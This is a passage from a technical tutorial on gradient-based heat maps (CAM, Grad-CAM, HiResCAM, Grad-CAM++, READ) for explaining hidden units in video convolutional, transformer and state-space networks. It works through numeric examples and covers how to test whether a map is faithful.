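Every part of the unit's value except the bias therefore comes from a specific place and time in the activation maps. If $u = 0.5$ and $b = -3$, the map has to sum to 3.5. The cells over a moving cup might total 5 and those over the table −1.5. Clipping removes the −1.5 and leaves a map that sums to 5, so the viewer no longer sees that the table lowered the unit's value. The heat map can also be bright when the unit is only just above zero, because the contributions in the map have to offset the bias of −3.

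The result depends on average pooling. In *SpeedNet*, Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) applied CAM to a network they trained to tell whether a video plays at normal speed or faster. Their network takes the maximum over space at each time step and then averages over time. Only each channel's peak cell at each time step contributes to the output, but the CAM formula assigns a value to every cell where the channel is active. The map's cells therefore don't add up to the score, and some bright cells may have had no effect on it.

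### At earlier layers

For a hidden unit in the middle of the network, gradients become useful at earlier layers, where they show which channels the unit depends on. The heat map shows where those channels are active, but it is now an approximation. Grad-CAM treats everything between the chosen layer and the score as a weighted sum, using the gradients computed for this one clip. Selvaraju and colleagues described the channel weights as a partial linearization of the rest of the network.

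Those slopes are reliable for small changes. But interpreting a heat map usually involves imagining a large change, such as removing the hand from the clip. Rectifiers, max pooling and self-attention can all alter the slopes over the course of such a change.

In the example of the hand pushing a cup, suppose one earlier channel detects the hand, with activation 3 in a single cell, and another detects the cup, with activation 2 in a single cell. The table gives the joint-averaging map, multiplied by $N$, for three units that combine the two channels differently.

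| How the unit combines the channels | Unit's value | Map at the hand | Map at the cup | Fall in value if the hand disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand + cup | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| max(0, hand + cup − 4) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| max(hand, cup) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The unit in the first row responds to either object alone, while the unit in the second row needs both to reach 4. The two units have identical heat maps, so a heat map can't show whether a unit requires the hand and the cup together. In the third row, the cup gets no colour, even though it would keep the unit's value at 2 if the hand disappeared.

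Averaging adds another error because the true slopes usually differ from cell to cell. For example, a unit in conv5b may give a channel positive weight in the middle of its filter and negative weight at the edges, and the average may not describe either region accurately.

### A unit that detects an onset

In video, averaging can cancel exactly the evidence that the researcher is looking for. A simple onset detector shows how. Consider a channel that responds to hands and has two time steps of four cells each. A later unit takes the channel's mean activation in time step 2 and subtracts its mean in time step 1:

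$$S = \frac14\sum_{y,x}A(2,y,x) - \frac14\sum_{y,x}A(1,y,x).$$

Its value is high when a hand appears partway through the clip. The gradient is $-\frac14$ in the four cells of step 1 and $+\frac14$ in the four cells of step 2.

The table compares a clip where the hand appears in step 2 with one where it stays in view throughout. In both, the hand occupies the same cell and gives an activation of 12 whenever it is visible. Each pair of numbers gives that cell's value at step 1 and then step 2.

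| | Hand appears in step 2 | Hand in view throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Channel's activation | 0, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Unit's score | 3 | 0 |
| Map with joint averaging | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Frame-by-frame map, clipped | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Frame-by-frame map, signed | 0, +3 | −3, +3 |

With joint averaging, the positive and negative gradients cancel, so the channel's weight is zero and the map is blank for every clip, even those that activate the unit most.

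With frame-by-frame averaging, the weights are $-\frac14$ and $+\frac14$, so the map highlights step 2. This is an improvement, but the clipped maps for the two clips are identical even though their scores are 3 and 0. Someone looking at the clipped map of a top clip would probably conclude that the unit detects a hand and miss that the hand has to be absent first.

The signed map keeps the negative values, so it distinguishes the two clips. In the second clip, it has −3 in step 1, which cancels the +3 in step 2 and gives the score of 0. But in the first clip, the one that would appear in the clip grid, the signed map still has 0 in step 1, so it doesn't show that the hand's absence allowed the score to be high. An absent hand has an activation of zero, so multiplying it by any gradient also gives zero.

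A researcher who has only the top clip can look at the signed weights, which are negative at step 1 whether or not a hand is there. They can also subtract a reference value, such as the channel's average over the corpus, from each activation before multiplying by the weight. If that average is 4 in the hand's cell at both time steps, the first clip gets $(0-4)\times(-\frac14) = +1$ in step 1 and $(12-4)\times\frac14 = +2$ in step 2, so the hand's absence in step 1 now counts as positive evidence. If the same average applies in the other cells, they get +1 in step 1 and −1 in step 2, because their activations are also below average. A different reference would change these values, so the heat map's caption should state which reference was used.

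### Displaying signed maps

Selvaraju and colleagues clipped negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and their method was worse at locating objects without the clipping. That reasoning suits a classifier whose classes compete for different parts of a picture. A hidden unit has no competing classes, so a negative cell is evidence that lowers the unit's value.

They also describe how to display the negative side on its own by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. For the clip with the hand in view throughout, this version highlights step 1 instead of step 2. Showing it next to the ordinary map conveys the same information as a signed map if both use the same brightness scale.

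For *SpeedNet*, Benaim and colleagues took the absolute value of the map to see which regions mattered at all. For a clip whose map is 3 in one time step and −3 in the other, this would give 3 in both and hide their opposite effects. They kept the signs for a video in which one part of the picture plays in slow motion and the rest at normal speed, and the map showed the two parts in different colours.

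A signed map needs a colour scale centred on zero. Dividing by the largest absolute value in the clip keeps zero in the centre. Rescaling from lowest to highest, as the OpenMMLab code does after clipping, would turn the most negative cell into 0, and readers could no longer tell positive values from negative ones.

### HiResCAM

Averaging within each time step rescues the onset detector because its gradients are constant within a step. A unit that detects rightward motion is harder. Reduce the picture to a left cell and a right cell, and let the unit compute

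$$S = A(1,\text{left}) - A(1,\text{right}) - A(2,\text{left}) + A(2,\text{right}).$$

A ball that moves from left to right and gives an activation of 6 in each time step produces a score of 12. The gradients are +1 and −1 in step 1, and −1 and +1 in step 2. They average to zero both within each step and over the whole clip, so both averaging rules give a blank map even though the unit responds strongly to the clip.

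In a real network, the cancellation is unlikely to be exact, and rescaling would stretch the small remainder to full brightness. This is worse than a blank map because the viewer would have no warning that something went wrong.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds over the channels:

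$$H(t,y,x) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t,y,x)}\,A_k(t,y,x).$$

The HiResCAM formula works for maps with any number of dimensions, so it applies to video unchanged. For the ball, it gives 6 in the left cell at step 1, 6 in the right cell at step 2, and 0 elsewhere, which add up to the score of 12. If the ball rolls left instead, the same two activations get −6 each and the score is −12. For the onset detector, HiResCAM gives the same numbers as the signed frame-by-frame map and has the same problem with an absent hand.

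Draelos and Carin point out that a single weight can only rescale a channel's activation map or flip all its signs at once. It cannot raise one cell relative to another. HiResCAM can, and for a unit that gives every cell its own fixed weight,

$$S = b + \sum_k\sum_{t,y,x} w_k(t,y,x)\,A_k(t,y,x),$$

the gradients are those weights and the HiResCAM map adds up to exactly $S - b$. This covers the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer, without pooling in between. If there is average pooling, the weights are equal across cells and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree apart from a constant factor and any clipping. For all other convolutional networks and layers, Draelos and Carin say that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. In the earlier table of hand and cup units, HiResCAM would give the same values as Grad-CAM, including the zero for the cup under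 max(hand, cup).

The choice of unit score matters more with HiResCAM. If the score is the unit's maximum activation, the map at the unit's own layer highlights only the peak cell, because the gradient is zero everywhere else. At an earlier layer, the map highlights only cells that can affect that peak. Both maps are correct for the maximum, but the unit may also have been active in the dark areas, which its activation map would show.

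### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* tries to fix a different weakness of averaging, which is that Grad-CAM tends to give small weights to channels that matter in only a few cells. In the paper's illustration, three channels are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, and the gradient is 1 wherever they are active. Their Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest feature nearly vanishes from the map. On a clip, averaging over space and time together would also give a small weight to a brief feature, such as the moment when fingers touch a cup.

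To compensate, Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and gives each its own coefficient. It applies an exponential to the score, $Y = e^{S}$, because the derivation needs higher derivatives. With $g = \partial S/\partial A_k(t,y,x)$ and the sums extended over time, the weight of channel $k$ is

$$w_k = \sum_{t,y,x}\beta_k(t,y,x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k(t,y,x)}\right), \qquad \beta_k(t,y,x) = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{t',y',x'}A_k(t',y',x')}.$$

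The map is again $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k w_k A_k)$. This formula for the coefficients assumes that only linear steps and rectifiers lie between the layer and the score. Self-attention is neither, so a transformer would need the longer formula with second and third derivatives.

Running it on the onset detector shows what happens to the negative evidence. When the hand appears in step 2, the activations sum to 12 and $g = \frac14$ in the four cells of that step, so

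$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 + 12\times\frac14} = \frac15, \qquad w = 4\times\frac15\times\frac{e^3}{4} = \frac{e^3}{5} \approx 4.0.$$

The map is 0 in step 1 and about 48 in step 2. When the hand stays in view, the activations sum to 24, $\beta$ is 1/8, and the score is 0, so $e^{0}=1$ and $w = 1/8$. The map is then 1.5 in both steps. Grad-CAM++ marks the hand in step 1 as evidence for the unit, although it lowers the score by 3, because the channel's weight leaves out the negative gradients from step 1 and the same positive weight applies to the whole clip.

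Grad-CAM++ avoids the blank map, and for units that only add up evidence, it may brighten small or brief features that would otherwise look too faint. A signed HiResCAM map is better for a unit that might compare one moment with another, as most candidate motion detectors might.

### Inactive units

A blank map can also mean that the unit was off. A rectified unit computes a value $z$ and outputs $\max(0,z)$, which has slope 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative or, by convention, zero. If $z$ is negative in every cell, a small change anywhere in the clip leaves the output at zero, so all the gradients are zero and every method described here produces a blank map.

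This seldom affects the clips in a top-activating grid, but it does affect the comparison clips used to test a label. Suppose the unit that computes max(0, hand + cup − 4) is given a clip of a hand waving in front of a wall. The hand contributes 3, so $z = -1$ and the output is 0. The map computed from the output is blank, as it would be for an empty room.

Using $z$ as the score fixes this. Its gradient doesn't pass through the final rectifier, so the map shows 3 at the hand, and the researcher can see from $z = -1$ that the clip fell just short of activating the unit. Earlier rectifiers can still block part of the gradient.

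If the unit score is the maximum, this substitution is harmless for active clips as well, because the slope at an active peak is 1 and $z$ and the output have the same gradients. If the score is the mean, averaging $z$ includes cells where the unit is off, which averaging the output leaves out, and a large area of strongly negative values could dominate the map. It is then better to use $z$ only for clips where the output is zero, and to label those maps as computed from $z$.

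A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $K$ strongest features at each position, has a stricter form of the same problem. Suppose the smallest value it keeps at some position is 2.0. A feature with a value of 1.9 there outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0, although 1.9 may be well above its usual level. For the flickering hand-pushing feature in Dokme and Vishwanath's SAE, a gradient map would be blank in the frames where the feature drops out. Computing the gradient of the feature's value before the TopK selection gives a map for those frames too.

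That value doesn't explain why the SAE dropped the feature, since the outcome also depended on the other features' values. A researcher can instead subtract the smallest value the SAE kept from the feature's value and use the difference, −0.1 in this case, as the score. The signed map then shows which parts of the clip raised the feature's value relative to that of the last feature kept, and which parts lowered it.

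## How precisely the map can locate a response

In many 3D networks, the last convolutional layer has only two time steps for a whole 16-frame clip, and in some it has one. The software that enlarges the Grad-CAM map fills in the colours for the frames in between, so the map laid over the clip usually changes smoothly from frame to frame even though the network did not produce a value for each one.

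### From sixteen frames to two time steps

A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, so its output is half as long as its input. The strides of successive layers multiply. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built I3D by extending an image network's filters into 3D. I3D's first convolution halves time, height and width. Its first two large pooling layers halve only height and width, because they found it helpful not to pool over time so early. The next two halve all three, so the total stride is 8 in time and 32 in height and width.

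R3D is a 3D version of the ResNet image network, and R(2+1)D splits each of its 3D filters into a spatial filter followed by a temporal one. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of R3D that downsamples the clip four times. The version in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?* (Hara, Kataoka and Satoh, 2017) adds a max-pooling layer near the start, so it downsamples the clip five times. The table gives time steps × height × width, calculated from the published strides.

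| | I3D | R3D, Tran and colleagues | R3D, Hara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input clip | 16 × 224 × 224 | 16 × 112 × 112 | 16 × 112 × 112 |
| After 1 reduction | 8 × 112 × 112 | 16 × 56 × 56 | 16 × 56 × 56 |
| After 2 | 8 × 56 × 56 | 8 × 28 × 28 | 8 × 28 × 28 |
| After 3 | 8 × 28 × 28 | 4 × 14 × 14 | 4 × 14 × 14 |
| After 4 | 4 × 14 × 14 | 2 × 7 × 7 | 2 × 7 × 7 |
| After 5 | 2 × 7 × 7 | none | 1 × 4 × 4 |

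Both final sizes appear in work on heat maps. *SWAG-V* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues) gives 7 × 7 cells by 2 time steps for I3D, R(2+1)D and a 3D ResNet. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) gives 4 × 4 cells by 1 time step for R3D and R(2+1)D. The extra pooling layer probably explains the difference. Two networks with the same name can differ this much, so it's worth printing the shape of the activation maps before interpreting a heat map.

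One cell in I3D's final map covers 8 frames and 32 × 32 pixels, which is 1/49 of the picture for about a third of a second at 25 frames a second. In the 4 × 4 map, a cell covers 1/16 of the picture for the entire clip. Mänttäri and colleagues spread 16 frames over each whole Something-Something video, so in a four-second video an 8-frame cell would last two seconds, long enough for a hand to reach a cup, push it and let go.

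If the feature map has only one time step, the heat map is the same in every frame. Uchiyama and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM failed to capture changes over time, but their R3D and R(2+1)D networks had only one time step, so no choice of channel weights could have captured them. Longer clips give more time steps, though each step still covers the same number of frames. I3D's usual 64-frame training clips produce eight time steps.

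### What interpolation adds

Suppose a two-step map has the value 0 at the cup in the first time step and 8 in the second. A common form of linear interpolation puts each value in the middle of its 8-frame block and joins them with a straight line:

| Frame | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

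The network produced only two values, 0 and 8, and interpolation filled in the frames between them. When the map is played as a video, the colour builds up over eight frames, and a viewer might conclude that the response grew as the hand approached. Contact in either frame 10 or frame 15 could produce the same ramp. Some software assigns the two values to the first and last frames instead, which stretches the ramp over the whole clip.

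A map with only two time steps is filled in by linear interpolation, so its brightness at each location can only rise, fall or stay level over the clip. It can't show a response that starts and ends mid-clip. If the fingers touch the cup in frames 8 and 9 and this raises the values at both time steps equally, the cup looks equally bright throughout the clip.

Curved interpolation can move the peak. Stergiou and colleagues enlarge their Saliency Tubes with splines, which are smooth curves through the measured values. If four neighbouring cells have values 0, 8, 8 and 0, one common cubic rule puts a 9 halfway between the two eights, so the brightest point is where the network has no cell.

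A simpler option is to copy each time step of the map across all the frames it covers, as *Emoception* (Xia, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does for ViViT. The colours jump at the block boundaries, so viewers can see how long each measurement lasts. For checking a unit, this is a better default than smoothing, preferably with the edges of the spatial cells left visible too.

### Cell size and receptive field

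As in C3D, a cell's receptive field is usually much larger than the block under it. Carreira and Zisserman give theoretical receptive fields for several points in I3D, and the other values in this table follow from the strides.

| Point in I3D | Map for a 16-frame clip | Block under one cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pooling layer | 8 × 56 × 56 | 2 frames, 4 × 4 pixels | 7 frames, 11 × 11 pixels |
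| After the second | 8 × 28 × 28 | 2 frames, 8 × 8 pixels | 11 frames, 27 × 27 pixels |
| After the third | 4 × 14 × 14 | 4 frames, 16 × 16 pixels | 23 frames, 75 × 75 pixels |
| After the fourth | 2 × 7 × 7 | 8 frames, 32 × 32 pixels | 59 frames, 219 × 219 pixels |

Two more groups of convolutions follow the fourth pooling layer. They widen the field to 91 frames and 347 × 347 pixels without changing the size of the map. (Carreira and Zisserman's largest figure, 99 frames and 539 × 539 pixels, also includes the final average pooling.)

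A cell displayed over frames 1 to 8 can therefore be bright because of something in frame 16. If a cup falls off a table near the end of the clip, the map may be bright before the fall. The network receives all 16 frames at once, so the later frames may have raised the earlier cell's value, and the early brightness doesn't show that the network anticipates the fall.

The receptive field contains every pixel that could affect the unit's response, but many of them may have had almost no effect in a given clip. A researcher has to change the input and run the model again to find out which ones mattered.

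### Ways to get a finer map

The easiest way to get a finer map is to use an earlier layer. After I3D's second pooling layer, a 16-frame clip still has eight time steps of 28 × 28 cells. But the gradients are then a rougher guide, because more of the network lies between the map and a late unit. Channels in earlier layers also tend to respond to simpler things, such as edges, so a bright edge in the map may be only a small part of what the unit requires.

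A researcher can draw one map per scale, for example after the second, third and fourth pooling layers, to compare fine timing with more complex features. It's best to keep the maps separate, because if the software rescales each one and adds them together, the sharp outlines come from the fine map even where most of the evidence came from the coarse map.

Reducing the temporal stride gives the last layer more time steps. Mänttäri and colleagues changed I3D from one time step per 8 frames to one per 2, so a 16-frame clip produced eight time steps instead of two. They trained the altered network from scratch. This takes more computation and produces a different model, so the method is unsuitable for explaining a unit in someone else's trained network. Lowering the stride without retraining is also risky, because later filters then receive time steps closer together than those they learned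 from.

Overlapping windows can give the map finer time resolution without changes to the model. If the network has one time step per 8 frames, running it on eight windows, each starting one frame later than the last, gives a value for every frame except those near the ends of the video. This takes eight times the computation, and each value can still depend on all 16 frames in its window.

The windows can also help with timing. Suppose the fingers touch the cup in frame 40 of a longer video. Every 16-frame window that starts at frames 25 through 40 contains the contact. If the unit's score collapses in the window that starts at frame 41, frame 40 is a good candidate for the frame the response depended on. The drop doesn't prove it, because that window also adds frame 56, and the frames it shares with the previous window have each moved one position earlier.

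Other methods assign values to regions of the video rather than to cells of the network's grid. SWAG-V, by Hartley and colleagues, divides the clip into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours that extend through time. It computes a modified gradient for every pixel and gives each superpixel the average of its pixels' gradients. One variant also uses the gradients to decide which pixels to group together. SWAG-V needs only one forward and one backward pass.

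The superpixel maps look far sharper than Grad-CAM's, and in a clip of capoeira their regions follow the moving legs. Much of this sharpness comes from the colours in the video, though. The method starts from 120 superpixels, which average about 1,670 pixels each for a clip of 16 × 112 × 112. That is only slightly smaller than a cell in a 2 × 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map, which covers 2,048. A region fits the shape of the leg better than a cell does, but it has only one value, so it can't show which part of the leg mattered, or in which of the region's frames.

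Uchiyama and colleagues cover part of the video and measure how the output changes. Each mask follows the movement of whatever lies under it, so it can hide a diver throughout a dive. Spacing the masks 8 pixels apart gives a 14 × 14 grid, which took 0.73 seconds per clip to compute on R3D, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM. A spacing of 4 pixels gives a 28 × 28 grid, which took 2.5 seconds. The map moves smoothly with the diver because the masks do. The method follows objects well but is poor at identifying which moment affected the output, because each mask produces only one score and stays on for the whole clip unless its target leaves the picture.

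### Tokens keep their place but not their content

Transformers often have finer grids. VideoMAE's grid of 8 × 14 × 14 tokens has one time step for every two frames and stays the same size in every layer. But self-attention mixes information between tokens, so a token's position may not show where in the clip its information came from.

Suppose one token over a hand has the value 10 and three tokens over a blank wall have the value 0. In each layer, every token adds a weighted average of all four to its own value, with a weight of 0.7 on the hand token and 0.1 on each wall token. After one layer, the hand token has the value 17 and each wall token has 7. After two, they have 31 and 21. Each wall token's value is now about two-thirds of the hand token's, although nothing is on the wall.

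This example leaves out most of a real transformer, but there too a bright token may have received its value from somewhere else in the clip. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. It applies CAM directly to average-pooled transformers, including a pretrained Swin model, on the grounds that tokens keep their correspondence to image regions. The tokens do keep their positions, and the map correctly divides the score among the final tokens, but it doesn't divide the score among the original patches.

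### Grad-CAM on ViViT and Video Swin

To use Grad-CAM on ViViT, a researcher removes the classification token, if there is one, and puts the remaining tokens back in their original order by time, height and width. The order needs checking because height and width are usually equal, so swapping them causes no error message and the map still looks plausible, but its bright areas are in the wrong places.

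Video Swin computes attention within small blocks of neighbouring tokens and shifts the blocks between layers, so content spreads more gradually than in a transformer with full attention. It also progressively merges tokens in space. Its tokens already form a grid, and a 32-frame clip of 224 × 224 pixels ends as 16 × 7 × 7 tokens. This grid divides time much more finely than I3D's but is equally coarse in space.

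The researcher must also decide where in each layer to read the tokens. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places, including the normalised tokens before attention, the attention weights and the layer's final output. The channel weights can come from gradients averaged over the patch tokens or from the classification token's gradients alone. Together with the choice of layer, these options give well over 100 plausible maps for one image and one class in a standard image transformer, by the paper's count. Some of its example maps highlight the dog in the picture, while others look almost inverted.

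Few papers explain which version of the map they show. Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues examined, mostly on still images, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified their version for transformers or explicitly relied on earlier work that had justified it. With video, researchers must also choose whether to average jointly or frame by frame. They can avoid picking the most appealing map by settling these choices on a few units and then using them unchanged on the rest.

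A popular choice is to read the normalised tokens just before attention. By the twelfth layer, these tokens have already been through eleven attention steps, so Wall and colleagues' remark that they don't yet include information from other patches is true only of the step about to happen.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. *Insights from Visual Cognition* (2026) compares last-layer Grad-CAM maps from its own video transformer and from Video Swin on two scenes, one with a moving camera and one with a moving object. Video Swin's map stays at the centre of the picture, which the paper takes as a sign that the model does not follow motion. Mixing in the last layer, or the way Grad-CAM averages gradients, could equally cause this. Maps from an earlier layer and from random clips would help separate these explanations. If random clips produce the same central patch,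 the patch is little evidence of how the model responds to any particular clip.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Attention weights record how much each token draws from every other token, so they offer a way to trace content back to its source. In the method that Xia and colleagues use on ViViT, each layer $l$ has a matrix of attention weights $\bar A^l$, averaged over its parallel attention heads, and a matrix of gradients $\bar G^l$ of the class score with respect to those weights. They combine the two as

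$$R^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar A^l \odot \bar G^l) + I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $I$, the identity matrix, stands for the part of each token that passes straight through the layer. They rescale every row to sum to 1 and multiply the matrices from the last layer back to the first. The classification token's row in the product then gives one value per input token.

The natural way to adapt this to a hidden unit is to replace the class score with the unit score, start at the unit's layer, and use the row of the token where the unit peaks. This addresses the wall problem because when a wall token's content came from the hand, the credit goes back to the hand.

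The result is still an approximation. It traces which tokens information moves between, but not what that information is. Averaging attention weights and gradients across heads before multiplying them can also lose evidence. If one head has an attention weight of 0.8 and a gradient of +1, and another has 0 and −1, the averages are 0.4 and 0, and their product is 0. Multiplying within each head first would give an average of 0.4.

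The map also depends on the scale of the unit's score. Multiplying a unit's output by 10 makes its gradients ten times larger but leaves the identity matrix unchanged, which shifts the balance between attention and direct passage in every layer. The map can therefore change even though the unit responds to the same clips. Dividing each unit's score by its typical size over the corpus before computing the gradients would make maps for different units easier to compare.

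### State-space video models

VideoMamba has no attention matrices to trace. It is a state-space model, which reads the tokens one after another and keeps a running state of fixed size. In simplified form, with input $u_s$ at step $s$, the state is

$$h_s = a_s h_{s-1} + b_s u_s,$$

and the final state after $L$ steps, starting from zero, is

$$h_L = \sum_{s=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{L} a_r\Big)\, b_s u_s.$$

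The factors $a_s$ and $b_s$ depend on the input, so the network can keep some tokens for longer than others. For a given clip the factors are fixed, and each term in the sum is one token's exact contribution to the state. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) builds a heat map from these terms in a single forward pass. VideoMamba has separate tokens for every frame, so the map needs no interpolation over time.

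VideoMamba's reading order favors the first frame, a problem that convolutional networks don't have. The model reads the clip in both directions, and the backward pass ends with the first frame followed by the classification token, which supplies the classifier's input. Tokens from the first frame are therefore multiplied by the fewest factors. If every factor were 0.99 and each frame had 196 tokens, a token one frame further from the classification token would keep only about 14% as much weight.

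In a test on 300 Kinetics-400 clips, the first frame was the most important in 86.7% of maps from Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and in 28.0% of maps from READ. Choosing a frame at random would give about 6%. Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference as a bias in Layer-CAM, the older method, but part of it could be real, since the architecture favours the first frame. READ also divides each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much could reach the classifier from that position regardless of content, which probably accounts for some of the reduction. The adjusted scores are suited to finding what stood out in a clip, but a researcher studying how much the model relied on each frame would want the unadjusted scores too.

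READ also corrects a smaller error in position. Before each scan, a short convolution mixes every token with the tokens before it, which shifts the credit to a neighbouring patch. READ passes the credit back in proportion to the convolution's weights, keeping it within the same frame.

The sum is exact only within a layer. Across layers, READ estimates how each contribution affects the class score. As in a transformer, a late token may already contain information from other parts of the video. Trędowicz and colleagues tested the method only on VideoMamba classifiers that use a classification token. Applying it to a hidden unit at an ordinary patch would require a decomposition that ends at that patch and includes tokens from both scan directions.

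## Testing whether the heat map is right

If a heat map is faithful, changing the bright regions of the clip changes the unit's score more than changing the dark ones. A map that covers the hand and the cup looks right to anyone who expects the unit to respond to hands and cups, whether or not it is faithful.

Maps can easily look sensible without being faithful, because the subject of a video is usually near the middle of the picture. Trędowicz and colleagues checked how often the brightest point of a map fell inside boxes drawn around the hands and objects in 300 Something-Something clips. It did so in 66% of frames for Layer-CAM on their small VideoMamba model, compared with 70% for a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, which depends on neither the model nor the clip.

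If a heat map highlights an empty background, the map may be wrong, or the unit may really be responding to the background. A researcher has to change the clip and run the model again to find out which.

### Deletion and insertion

For one unit and one clip, a deletion test removes the hottest parts of the clip first and measures how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts with an empty clip and restores the hottest parts first.

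1. Compute the heat map and rank its cells from hottest to coldest.
2. Record the unit score for the original clip, and for a version with a filler such as black in place of every pixel.
3. Replace the pixels under the hottest cell, in the frames that cell covers, and record the new score. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original is left.
4. Start again from the fully replaced clip and restore the cells in the same order, recording the score each time.
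5. Average the scores from each run, and subtract the deletion average from the insertion average.
6. Repeat with the cells in random order, and with a control region of the same size as the hot one.

Suppose a clip has eight cells. A hand in one cell adds 3 to the unit's score, a cup in another adds 2, and the other six add nothing. Each run gives nine readings, including the starting score.

| Order of cells | Deletion average | Insertion average | Difference |
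|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, cup, then the rest | 0.78 | 4.22 | 3.44 |
| Random, averaged over many orders | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| The rest, then cup, then hand | 4.22 | 0.78 | −3.44 |

A conv5b map has 98 cells, so removing them one at a time in both directions takes almost 200 runs of the model. Removing several at once takes far fewer runs. Trędowicz and colleagues used 14 steps in each direction, or 28 runs.

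Removing cells in random order is a fairly weak comparison, because it leaves scattered holes in the clip, while the hot cells usually form a block that can hide a whole hand. A fairer control removes a block of the same shape, for the same frames, from somewhere else in the picture. Some of these control blocks should be near the middle, because removing the centre does some damage by itself. When Trędowicz and colleagues ranked patches within each frame of Something-Something clips, the fixed central blob scored 0.101 and a random map −0.031.

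A correct map can also fail a deletion test if the unit score is a maximum. Suppose the clip contains two cups that excite the unit almost equally. Deleting the cup that is brighter on the map barely changes the score, because the other cup then sets it. Deleting both should lower the score much more, which shows that the second cup was keeping it high.

Deletion and insertion also favour maps of different sizes, as Uchiyama and colleagues found on the action dataset UCF101. On their R3D network, SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the best deletion score (0.058, where lower is better) and the worst insertion score (0.357, where higher is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.206 on deletion and 0.632 on insertion. They suggest that SmoothGrad does well on deletion because it marks small regions, while Grad-CAM does well on insertion because it marks large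 ones. If only one score is reported, the choice of score could therefore determine which method ranks higher.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so "removing" a region means replacing it. Each common filler leaves something different behind.

| Filler | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Everything in the region | Nothing | Hard edges, and a sudden change if it starts mid-clip |
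| Heavy blur | Fine detail | Colour, rough shape and movement | Very little |
| A frozen frame | Movement | The object's appearance | A jump where playback resumes |

If a unit responds to the shape of a hand, freezing the hot region leaves the hand visible, so the score hardly falls and a correct heat map fails the test. Blurring works better for this unit because it destroys the fingers. For a unit that responds to rightward motion, freezing removes the motion, but blurring may hardly change the score because a blurred hand still moves to the right.

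Filling a region with black removes everything in it, but the training data probably contained few black rectangles, and a unit that responds to edges or sudden changes may even score higher. Many models subtract an average colour from every pixel before processing the clip. Setting the input to zero after that step produces the average colour rather than black, so it helps to check what the altered clip looks like. Scoring a fully replaced clip can show whether the filler itself affects the unit. If the unit scores 9 on the original and 4 on a completely black clip, black is not a neutral filler for it.

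Uchiyama and colleagues tried a less conspicuous filler for some of their maps, drawing replacement values from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding patches. With transformers and state-space models, you can instead leave the removed tokens out of the sequence.

The choice of removal method can reverse a comparison. Trędowicz and colleagues ran their tests once with an average colour as filler and once with the tokens left out. They also varied a step in READ that dims cells where the contributions of different layers cancel. On Something-Something v2, weakening this step improved the score for ranking all cells together when they used the filler, but worsened it when they left the tokens out. A researcher should therefore use at least two removal methods and trust a map more if it beats the controls under both.

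*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies a more drastic remedy called remove-and-retrain. It deletes the hottest pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what remains, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. If the maps marked the important pixels, the new classifier's accuracy should fall steeply. This can't test a map for one hidden unit, because a unit in the new network, such as channel 37, has no particular connection with the same-numbered unit in the original.

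### The Grad-CAM++ results on video

*Grad-CAM++* reports an early test of this kind on video, with a shortcut in place of step-by-step deletion. It multiplies the video by its heat map, so that the hottest pixels keep their brightness and the coldest turn black, and then runs the model once. If $Y_i$ is the model's confidence in its predicted class for video $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence in the same class after the multiplication, then

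$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. Videos whose confidence rises count as a drop of zero, and a second measure gives their share. The test used C3D and about 3,000 videos from Sports-1M, a large collection of YouTube sports videos.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence | 95.26% | 59.79% |
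| Videos where confidence rose | 0.84% | 6.68% |
| Videos where this method had the smaller drop | 5.91% | 94.09% |

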